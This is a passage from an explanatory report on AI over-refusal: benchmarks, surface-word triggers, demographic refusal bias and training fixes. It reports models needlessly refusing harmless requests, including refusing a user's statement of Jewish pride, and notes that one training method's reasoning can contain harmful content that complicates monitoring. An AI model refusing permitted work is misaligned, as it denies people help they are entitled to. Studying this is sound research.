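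The most important assumption is that refusal is the only alternative to full help. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, call refusal a "false binary", since a model can often respond without refusing or giving the harmful answer. Suppose a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details gives a harmless user $0.2B$ less benefit than full help, and does 1% as much harm as full help if the request is harmful. With $H = 100B$, full help is best when $p$ is below 0.2%, a partial answer is best between 0.2% and 44%, and refusal is best above that. Adding one percentage point to every estimate now leads to very few extra refusals, but no one gets a full answer.

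The rule also requires a realistic estimate of $p$, which depends on who is sending the requests.

### How models learn to refuse on surface cues

A language model does not normally calculate $p$. It is fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with refusals, and it learns to refuse new requests that resemble them. Some of that resemblance may be unrelated to harm. If "kill" appears mostly in harmful training requests, for example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting.

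Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the idea by removing only the harm from harmful training requests. For example, they turned a request about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents into one about how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They then rewrote each harmless request in three ways, each less like the original. The last version of the filing cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

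The table shows how often two models refused these harmless prompts before and after safety fine-tuning. Training gave refusals of harmful requests a weight of 0.2 and helpful answers to harmless requests a weight of 0.8. The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that rarely refused anything before this training.

| Prompt | Llama 3, before (%) | Llama 3, after (%) | Llama 2, before (%) | Llama 2, after (%) |
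|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless remnant | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Same details, new wording | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Several details dropped | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Refusals fell as the prompts became less like the training requests. Rewording alone made almost no difference, so the models were reacting to the people, objects and actions in a request as well as to its exact words. Xue and colleagues also found that, in the models' internal representations, the harmless queries a model refused were closer to the remnants than those it answered were.

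The Llama 3 model also refused 96% of grade-school math problems when general instructions were used as the harmless training data. These problems have little in common with harmful requests, so resemblance does not explain every refusal. In this case, training seems to have made the model prone to refusing requests in general.

A single word can also affect whether a model refuses. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, changed one word at a time in prompts for eight open models. When they added an unrelated word associated with harm, such as "bomb", to the end of harmful requests that the models had been answering, refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. Qwen3.5-4B's refusals rose even on prompts where it could name the stray word in a separate chat.

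Harmless requests showed the same sensitivity. Replacing one word with a synonym that has no association with harm lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing a neutral word changed them by at most 2 points. Zhang and colleagues also used Qwen3.5-4B's internal activations to rank 71,583 words by how strongly each one pushed the model toward refusal. Adding one of the ten highest-ranked words to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused raised refusals by an average of 37 points.

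Reliance on surface cues also weakens protection against harmful requests. Adding style words such as "poetic" or "whimsical" to harmful requests lowered refusals by 19 points, and replacing the most alarming word with a milder synonym lowered them by 8 to 23 points. Words that the researchers expected to lower refusals, such as "educational" and "professional", did not. A model that responded to the request as a whole would refuse fewer harmless requests and answer fewer harmful ones, so some remedies train models on harmless requests that contain alarming words.

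These experiments change a single word, so they are good evidence that wording causes refusals. They are weaker evidence about where the sensitivity comes from, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare models before and after safety training. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, and other language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

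XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, definitions, historical events and violence in games. They also made small edits to turn the safe prompts into 200 unsafe ones, so that a model could not do well by answering everything. They labeled the models' responses by hand.

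The table combines full and partial refusals. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

| Model | Safe prompts refused (%) | Unsafe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6 | 100 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6 | 36.0 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 18.8 | 96.5 |
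| GPT-4 | 8.4 | 99.5 |

Adding a safety prompt to Mistral 7B made it refuse far more prompts, both safe and unsafe. Llama 2's system prompt doubled its refusals of safe prompts and added no measurable protection, because the model already refused every unsafe prompt without it. GPT-4 refused fewer safe prompts and more unsafe ones than Mistral 7B did with the safety prompt.

XSTest is small, and its prompts are short English questions, some of them contrived. Newer models handle most of them correctly. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 340 safe prompts and marked the likely trigger words. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused about 4% of these prompts, and Qwen2-VL about 27%. Fictional settings led to the most refusals. Qwen2-VL fully or partly refused more than half of the prompts that asked it to play characters such as a mage who assassinates with dream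 magic.

OR-Bench replaces handwritten prompts with an automated process:

1. A lightly safeguarded model, Mixtral 8x7B, writes harmful prompts in ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm.
2. The same model rewrites each one into five prompts that should be safe but still look suspicious.
3. Three other models vote on whether each rewritten prompt is safe, and Cui and colleagues keep those with a majority.

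The resulting dataset has 80,000 harmless prompts and about 600 harmful ones. Most studies use a hard subset of around 1,000 harmless prompts, each refused by at least three leading models.

This selection may have let some harmful prompts into the hard subset. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. The true number is probably lower, but leading models were most likely to refuse the harmful prompts that passed the vote. Some apparent over-refusals on the hard subset may therefore be correct refusals.

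### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means that two rankings match exactly. For example, successive versions of GPT-3.5-turbo reduced refusals of the hard harmless prompts from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues concluded that most models gain safety by refusing more of the harmless requests.

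*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026), an audit of 21 open models, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found a correlation of only −0.03 between the over-refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate on OR-Bench prompts, and describes the two failures as effectively independent.

| Model | Over-refusal rate (%) | Harmful compliance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
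| Falcon3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two papers measure safety. Cui and colleagues count refusals of harmful prompts, so both of their measures are refusal rates and rise with a general tendency to refuse. Al Hasan and Biswas count harmful answers. A response that corrects the premise of a harmful prompt counts as a failure to refuse in OR-Bench but as safe in the audit.

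Newer models still show the strong correlation when both measures are refusal rates. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates for 17 open models, some of them tested with reasoning both on and off, on OR-Bench's hard and harmful prompts. With text-only prompts, the rank correlation between the two rates is about 0.8.

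The audit's near-zero correlation also depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation is about −0.4, so models with more needless refusals tend to give fewer harmful answers. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is about −0.3 even with Airavata included. Both figures suggest a moderate trade-off, though with so few models neither clearly differs from zero.

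Measurement error may also hide some of the relationship, because random errors in a measure tend to pull its correlations toward zero. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. The two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but their harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. They disagreed most about answers that gave indirect help or began with a disclaimer.

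The contrast between Qwen-2.5-7B and Airavata does not depend on any of this. It shows that frequent refusals don't guarantee safety and that a model can have low rates of both unsafe answers and needless refusals, at least on direct requests. Disguised requests are much harder, as the attacks on the larger Qwen2.5-14B showed, so Qwen-2.5-7B's low rates don't show that a model can resist attacks without refusing needlessly.

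### Why comparing models cannot reveal one recipe's trade-off

Two models can differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones and in how readily they refuse. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Let $h$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $f$ the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(h) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(h) + z(f)\big]$$

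where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A higher $d'$ means better separation, and a lower $c$ means a greater readiness to refuse. The formulas assume that the model's internal evidence of harm follows a normal distribution with the same spread for harmful and harmless requests.

The next table shows the share of harmful requests refused by models from two imaginary training recipes, one with a separation of 2 and the other with a separation of 3.

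| Separation | Harmful refused when 5% of harmless are refused | Harmful refused when 20% of harmless are refused |
|---|---|---|
| $d' = 2$ | 64% | 88% |
| $d' = 3$ | 91% | 98% |

With each recipe, a model that refuses more harmful requests also refuses more harmless ones. But suppose one developer releases a strict model from the weaker recipe and another releases a lenient model from the better one. The strict model refuses 88% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, while the lenient model refuses 91% and 5%. The lenient model is better on both measures, so comparing only these two models would suggest that there is no trade-off.

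Real comparisons mix the two effects in the same way. In the audit, models from the same family resembled each other more than models from different families did. This suggests that the training recipe matters, but each family had too few generations for a firm statistical conclusion.

Changing one model's instructions comes closer to isolating the trade-off. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt. After allowing for other factors, the choice of model explained 91% of the variation in separation, and the type of prompt explained 8%. The type of prompt explained more of the variation in readiness to refuse, at 29%. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under those that stressed answering. More explicit prompts also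 increased refusals without reliably improving separation. The results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less certain because each received only 28 to 30 requests.

The amount of over-refusal that comes with a given gain in safety differs between models. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 points on harmful prompts and 55 points on hard harmless ones. For Mistral's large model, the increases were about 20 points and only 10 points. *RISA* (2026) changed the refusal threshold directly and found a similar trade-off, in which a higher threshold reduced over-refusal slightly but could weaken protection against harmful prompts.

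These tests show what happens when a developer adjusts a finished model. Training can also change separation, so to measure a recipe's trade-off, a developer has to train several versions of the model that differ in only one setting. Coalson and Hong did this by varying the weight on harmless prompts, and most needless refusals disappeared with little loss of protection.

### Refusals fall unevenly on different groups

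A group's name can also act as a surface cue. If hateful training requests often mention a group, a model may learn to refuse harmless requests that mention it as well. On ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about different groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it could not give a response that might seem discriminatory.

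Overall refusal rates can exaggerate such differences, because some groups appear more often in hateful prompts, which models rightly refuse. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculated each group's rate as if every group had the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts. This changed the rates by up to 1.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for the European model Teuken. The mix of prompts cannot explain the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, which count only harmless prompts.

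Protection against harmful requests is also uneven. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, adapted 800 harmful requests from the WildGuardMix dataset by replacing the target with 41 different groups. Because only the group changed, differences in refusal must come from the group's name or from chance. They tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024.

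| Attribute | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jewish | Taoist |

Not every model followed these averages. GPT-4o, for instance, showed no statistically significant difference by gender. Models often refused much more when a transgender identity was added to a nationality or religion than they did for the nationality or religion alone. But when they already refused often for both groups, such as Mexican and transgender, the rate for the combination usually fell between the rates for each group alone.

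The model should refuse these harmful requests, so a low refusal rate means the group gets less protection. Some groups may therefore face more needless refusals when they discuss their own lives, while the model may write more abuse aimed at other groups.

Models may protect disabled people less than some other groups. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9.0% of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 4.2% of hateful prompts overall. In the XSTest experiments, Mistral 7B with a safety prompt refused to justify discrimination against Romani and non-binary people but complied when asked to justify it against disabled and transgender people. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety training data contains too few examples of attacks on disabled people, but they could not check this.

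The evidence about harmful answers is weaker for the better-protected models. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.20% for prompts about women and 0.04% for prompts about Muslims. Changing the judge shifts the rate by more than that difference, since the model's overall rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. The differences in needless refusals are more reliable, because the judges largely agreed about which responses were refusals.

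## Training methods that lower the price

A training method can reduce over-refusal in two ways. It can make the model more willing to answer all requests, which also increases harmful compliance. This only moves the model along the frontier, the set of best available combinations of safety and helpfulness. Or the method can make the model better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests (a higher $d'$), which moves the frontier itself.

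To show that the frontier has moved, a test needs to find less over-refusal, no increase in harmful compliance and no loss of general ability. General ability matters because a damaged model may give vague or garbled answers, which count as neither refusals nor harmful help. The test should include disguised harmful requests as well as direct ones.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained o3, a 2025 reasoning model, to decide whether to answer or refuse each request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. o3 fully answered the neutral prompt and refused one that sounded slightly more suspicious, although an answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

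Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each response the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

where $s$ measures how well the response follows the content policy and $h$ measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. The scores in this table are invented to show how the reward works on a risky request.

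| Response | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The reward for a bare refusal is no higher than for dangerous instructions, so the model can't get a high reward by refusing everything, as it could in adversarial training that includes no harmless prompts.

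OpenAI tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It ran both on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer than the refusal-trained one on requests with unclear intent, and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious requests. Automated graders scored the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4. The safe-completion version scored slightly higher on benign and unclear requests, and more than a point higher on malicious ones.

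Some of this gain could come from a change in what counts as safe, because OpenAI also loosened its policy on illicit behavior to allow more general information. Human ratings are a useful check because the reviewers did not see the policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they rated 90% of the safe-completion responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained responses. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained response more helpful in 30%.

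OpenAI then used the method in GPT-5. Compared with o3, GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. Graders judged the potential harm moderate or high in 14.7% of its unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking and o3 also differ in architecture, training data and ability, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method. On the biology prompts, the two models in the controlled pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

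The method has some drawbacks:

- **Partial help with harmful aims.** The safe-completion version in the controlled pair gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor. The graders also scored one response at a time, so they would not have noticed a user assembling dangerous instructions from several general answers.
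- **Less help for some honest users.** On the neutral pyrotechnics prompt, GPT-5 withheld the numbers that o3 had provided and offered a checklist of questions for suppliers. A licensed professional would have found o3's answer more useful.
- **Dependence on judge models.** Two reward models supply the whole training signal, so the policy can learn to exploit errors in either.

The paper provides good evidence of a better balance on real traffic. It doesn't fully meet the standard for showing that the frontier moved, because it does not report general-ability scores for the controlled pair or test deliberate attacks separately.

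### Exploring the harmful reading before answering

Another approach improves the model's reasoning before it answers. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) fine-tunes models to reflect on a request first, which makes them rely less on alarming words when deciding whether to refuse. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward a model for thinking through the harmful version of a request, as long as its final answer is safe.

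Kim and Kumar first tested four open reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The models' reasoning rarely became harmful, but when it did, the answer tended to as well. They argue that a model that can't recover from harmful reasoning has to refuse at the first sign of danger, while one that can recover has time to work out what the user wants.

Their method, SEAR, uses two rewards on harmful prompts:

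$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min\big(\text{harm}(z),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{harm}(y)$$

Here $z$ is the reasoning, $y$ is the answer, and the harm score comes from an automated moderation tool. The cap of 0.3 means the model gains nothing from more extreme reasoning. On harmless prompts, the model gets a reward for being helpful and not refusing.

Adding the two rewards did not work well. The answers became safe early in training, after which the reward for harmful reasoning dominated. Harmful reasoning then spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. When Kim and Kumar skipped samples whose answers were already safe, the reasoning became less harmful instead of more. The version that worked applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning tokens and the answer reward only to the answer tokens.

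The table compares three models trained from the same starting point with the same data. The trade-off score combines resistance to two automated attacks with compliance on three sets of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. The last two columns show safety scores for the final answer when an attacker has written a harmful start to the model's reasoning.

| Rewards on harmful prompts | Trade-off score | Answer safety, ClearHarm | Answer safety, Fortress |
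|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Both, added together | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Both, applied separately (SEAR) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

The trade-off score is a poor measure of balance because it is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, slightly more than a model with both rates at 70%. SEAR's score is high enough that each rate must be at least 85%, since neither can exceed 100%, but a score can rise without both rates improving. Kim and Kumar also plot the two rates separately and place SEAR on the frontier.

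The harmless test sets were not part of the training data, although about a tenth of the harmless training prompts were similar ones from OR-Bench. SEAR also had the highest average score of the three models on five tests of mathematics, science and reading, so the harmful reasoning does not seem to have damaged its general ability. But all these results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and no one has shown that they hold for a large deployed one.

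Training is fairly resource-intensive because it samples eight responses per prompt and uses a moderation tool, a reward model and GPT-5-mini as judges. Results also varied between runs, so Kim and Kumar trained with each method four times and averaged the weights.

The most unusual drawback is that the model's reasoning can itself contain harmful content. In one published example, the model works out how to threaten a blackmail victim before refusing to help. Kim and Kumar care mainly about the final answer, but a developer would have to hide such reasoning from users. Monitoring the reasoning for signs of real misbehavior would also be harder, because harmful content there would no longer be rare.

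### Separating lookalikes before safety training

Safe completions and SEAR both need reinforcement learning and judge models. Another option takes fewer resources: it adds a short stage before ordinary safety fine-tuning that teaches the model to tell harmful requests from harmless lookalikes.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, start from how refusals spread. When a model learns to refuse prompt $x$, its probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ also changes, by an amount roughly proportional to the similarity of the two prompts' gradients:

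$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \;\propto\; K(x', x)$$

They found that this similarity was high between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes and stayed high throughout safety training. Learning to refuse one kind therefore increases refusals of the other.

Their method, contrastive refinement, works as follows:

1. Take 250 harmless lookalikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts.
2. At a middle layer of the model, compare the internal features of pairs of prompts. Pull pairs of the same kind toward a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, and push mixed pairs below 0.25. Pairs further from these targets get more weight.
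3. Keep the later layers fixed during this stage.
4. Run ordinary safety fine-tuning on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals.

Lu and colleagues try to prove that separating the features must also reduce $K$, but one step is wrong. It treats the inner product of two gradients as an upper bound on the product of their lengths, but the correct inequality is the reverse. Their measurements are better evidence, since $K$ between harmful prompts and lookalikes fell substantially after this stage.

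The fairest comparison is with a model that had the same lookalikes added directly to its fine-tuning data. The win rate is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a model's answers to those of a model with ordinary safety fine-tuning.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench answered (%) | OKTest answered (%) | Safe on harmful prompts (%) | MMLU (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Lookalikes added | 69 | 76 | 77 | 59 | 50.1 |
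| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Contrastive refinement | 83 | 86 | 81 | 58 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lookalikes added | 53 | 85 | 95 | 72 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive refinement | 71 | 94 | 94 | 70 | 45.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Lookalikes added | 59 | 87 | 91 | 60 | 49.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Contrastive refinement | 85 | 92 | 91 | 59 | 46.0 |

All three models answered many more harmless requests and were about as safe or safer. OR-Bench and OKTest (another set of harmless prompts with alarming words) were not used in training, so the gain extends beyond the training prompts. This better tradeoff between safety and over-refusal came with some loss of general ability. The two larger models' win rates fell by about 4 points, and all three models lost 3 to 6 points on OpenBookQA, a science quiz.

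The extra stage took less than a minute, compared with about 18 to 24 minutes for the safety fine-tuning. It needed more memory on the larger models, because Lu and colleagues updated the model's weights directly instead of training a small add-on. Training for five passes through the data instead of three lowered the smallest model's win rate from 51.8% to 44.3%.

A rival team, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), got much weaker results from contrastive refinement. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, they trained models with it, with plain fine-tuning, and with their own method, GOAL, using lookalikes in all three. Like contrastive refinement, GOAL separates the features of harmful prompts and lookalikes, but it does so during safety training. It also removes the part of each lookalike's update that points in the main directions of the updates from harmful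 prompts. The second column of numbers is the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench.

| Model | Training | Harmless requests answered, average of five tests (%) | Safe responses (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 76.0 | 96 | 50.2 |
| Gemma-7B | Contrastive refinement | 77.4 | 89 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-7B | GOAL | 85.7 | 97 | 50.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 85.5 | 96 | 47.0 |
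| Llama-2-7B | Contrastive refinement | 86.3 | 94 | 44.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | GOAL | 90.9 | 96 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | Plain fine-tuning | 84.0 | 97 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | Contrastive refinement | 81.4 | 94 | 51.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | GOAL | 89.7 | 97 | 53.6 |

In the rerun, contrastive refinement was less safe than plain fine-tuning on every model, and its answer rate on harmless requests was at most 1.4 points higher. On the largest model it was worse on all three measures. The test may have put it at a disadvantage, because all three models had already been through safety training, which the method is meant to precede. Chen and colleagues also had more reason to tune GOAL than to tune the competing methods. Even so, a developer can't assume that the original gains will carry over to a model that already refuses too much.

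Plain fine-tuning did surprisingly well. The original Llama-2-7B chat model answered 61.9% of the harmless requests. After training on 500 examples, 100 of them lookalikes with helpful answers, it answered 85.5%, and its JailbreakBench score did not change. Some of the improvement was on prompts from the same sources as the training data, but compliance also rose from 76% to 92% on OKTest, which was not a source. Plain fine-tuning is therefore worth trying before more complicated methods, and is a useful baseline for any new one.

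### Explaining a refusal without the stock sentence

The text of the refusals matters too. Most safety datasets pair harmful requests with responses that begin with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explain why. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, removed the stock sentence and trained models only on the explanations.

They fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier safety training, on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. The table shows how often each model answered harmless requests from XSTest and OKTest and complied with harmful ones from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Partial refusals of harmless requests did not count as answers.

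| Model | Safety responses | XSTest (%) | OKTest (%) | AdvBench (%) | MaliciousInstruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence and reasons | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasons only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | Sentence and reasons | 49 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | Reasons only | 75 | 77 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sentence and reasons | 44 | 51 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reasons only | 68 | 69 | 0 | 3 |
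| Qwen2.5-7B | Sentence and reasons | 37 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasons only | 65 | 76 | 3 | 3 |

The improvement on Gemma clearly moved the frontier, because harmful compliance did not rise. On Llama, harmful compliance rose on one test, but the gain in harmless answers outweighed it, with $d'$ on XSTest and MaliciousInstruct increasing from about 1.8 to 2.1.

The result for Mistral is less clear. With XSTest and AdvBench, its $d'$ rises only from 2.3 to 2.4, so most of the change could be a greater willingness to answer everything. The results are better on four jailbreak-style benchmarks, which disguise the harmful requests. Mistral's average harmful compliance there was 15% with reasons only and 16% with the stock sentence included, and Llama's was 20% and 21%.

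General ability did not consistently decline. The average over six benchmarks fell by 0.8 points on Llama and rose by 0.6 on Mistral. Individual scores changed more. For example, MMLU fell by 5.8 points on Llama and rose by 4.3 on Mistral.

Several further tests on Llama-3.1-8B help explain why the stock sentence does so much damage:

- **Position.** With the sentence at the end of the response instead of the beginning, compliance on XSTest rose from 39% to 60%.
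- **Wording.** With 15 differently worded refusals in place of one style of sentence, it rose to 55%.
- **A friendly opening.** When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", compliance was only 44%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing.

These results suggest that the repetition is as harmful as the refusal itself. If every safety response starts with the same words, the model can learn to produce those words in reaction to a surface cue, and a refusal follows. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also links false refusals to repetitive safety data. Safety data scored 0.048 on the paper's measure of variety in two-word sequences, while general instruction data scored 0.205.

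Explanations work better when they are specific. Those that named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, raised Llama's XSTest compliance to 80%, compared with 66% for those that referred only to "this kind of behavior."

The method adds almost nothing to the cost of training, apart from having a large model rewrite the responses once. Kim and Kim report the same trend in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the main results held when GPT-5.1 was used as a second judge. However, these were research models with very little fine-tuning, and they still failed to answer about a quarter to two-fifths of the harmless requests. The effect could be smaller in a deployed model with a much larger and more varied training set.

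The new responses can also be unclear. When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama model explained that this is illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help for problems with the home, without explicitly declining. The study does not test how users react to such answers.

### Adjusting a finished model

A developer can also reduce over-refusal after training by changing a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. SCANS strengthens or weakens a refusal-related direction in these activations, depending on whether the prompt looks harmful. Another method, Surgical, finds a direction associated with false refusals and removes it. Neither method requires retraining, and a developer can adjust the strength of either at any time.

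These fixes often reduce safety. Lu and colleagues applied SCANS and Surgical to models that had just been fine-tuned for safety. SCANS lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 72% to 65% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 93% to 88% on LLaMA-3-8B. Surgical lowered that share by 2 points on the two larger models but raised it by 6 points on the smallest. Surgical also made ordinary answers worse, with a win rate of only 35.7% on Qwen2.5-7B.

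Lu and colleagues argue that models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones because the two kinds of prompt produce overlapping activations. When they sorted XSTest prompts into two clusters by their activations, the clusters matched the true labels less than 76% of the time at every layer. This probably understates how well the activations separate the prompts, because the clustering didn't use the labels and a classifier trained on them could do better.

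Compliance with harmless requests can rise without a loss of safety. In tests by Chen and colleagues, SCANS raised the Llama-2-13B chat model's average compliance with such requests from 60% to 78% without lowering its safety scores, but on Gemma-7B it lowered both compliance and safety.

Activation fixes can add to the benefits of better training data. When Kim and Kim applied SCANS to the Llama model trained on reasons only, compliance rose from 71% to 74% on XSTest and from 60% to 68% on OKTest, while harmful compliance fell by a point on both tests. They could not apply Surgical to the same model because every direction it found would have changed the model's ordinary output too much.

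## How a developer can choose an operating point

Better training methods widen the choice between safety and helpfulness, but someone still has to choose. The same goes for a hedge against shifted preferences, whose radius the developer has to set. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Name the shift. "Users may differ from labelers" is too vague to hedge against, while "the minority's share of users may rise from 20% to 30%" defines an uncertainty set.
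2. Estimate how large the shift could be.
3. Train the model at several radii, including zero, and tune each version equally well.
4. Plot each version's quality on the expected preferences against its quality under the feared shift.
5. State the costs of each kind of failure, and choose a version by them.
6. Measure the shift and the failures again after release.

### Measuring differences between groups

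If a developer is worried that the mix of users will change, a survey can help set the radius. In the example with answers A, B and C, 20% of labelers belong to the minority. If 28% of 400 surveyed users do, the estimated total variation distance between labelers and users is 0.08. With sampling error, the true share could be from about 24% to 32%, so the distance could be as large as 0.12. The robust policy switches to the bland answer C at a radius of 0.10, so the survey doesn't settle whether the radius should be above or below that point.

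However, the developer already knows about most of that 0.12, because the survey shows that the labelers' mix is out of date. The developer can correct the mix by giving the minority's comparisons more weight. With an expected share of 28%, A is worth 0.72 and C is still worth 0.70, and the radius only has to cover the remaining 0.04. C is still the robust choice, but it now gives up 0.02 relative to A instead of 0.10. Developers should therefore reweight for the part of a shift they know about and use the radius to cover the rest.

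If groups disagree about the same answers, a developer can measure the disagreement by having people from each group label the same sample of pairs. Suppose 70% of labelers and 60% of new users prefer the first answer in a pair. On DPO-PRO's scale, the difference is $(0.6-0.7)^2/(0.7\times0.3)$, so a radius of about 0.05 would cover it. Such estimates need many labels per pair. With only 20, chance alone often produces a difference this large, and a radius based on the most extreme pair would mostly reflect noise.

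### Measuring errors in the reward model

Wang and colleagues set the budget for their regret-robust method by comparing two reward models before training. The starting model answers a small pilot set of prompts, and both the proxy and a stronger held-out model score the answers. The total absolute difference between the scores for a prompt gives a first estimate of the budget $\delta$.

Suppose the proxy scores three answers 1, 0.8 and 0, and the stronger model scores them 0.7, 0.9 and 0. The total difference is 0.4, and with that as the budget, the regret-robust policy gives the second answer 25% of the time. This works only if the two models' scores are on the same scale. If the stronger model gave every answer one extra point, the total difference would rise to 2.8, although the answers' relative quality would be the same.

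The pilot answers come from the starting model, so they reveal little about answers that only become common during training. The budget therefore grows as the policy drifts:

$$\delta = \delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the pilot estimate and $\alpha$ sets how fast the budget grows. The reason for using the KL divergence is an inequality that holds for any $\lambda > 0$:

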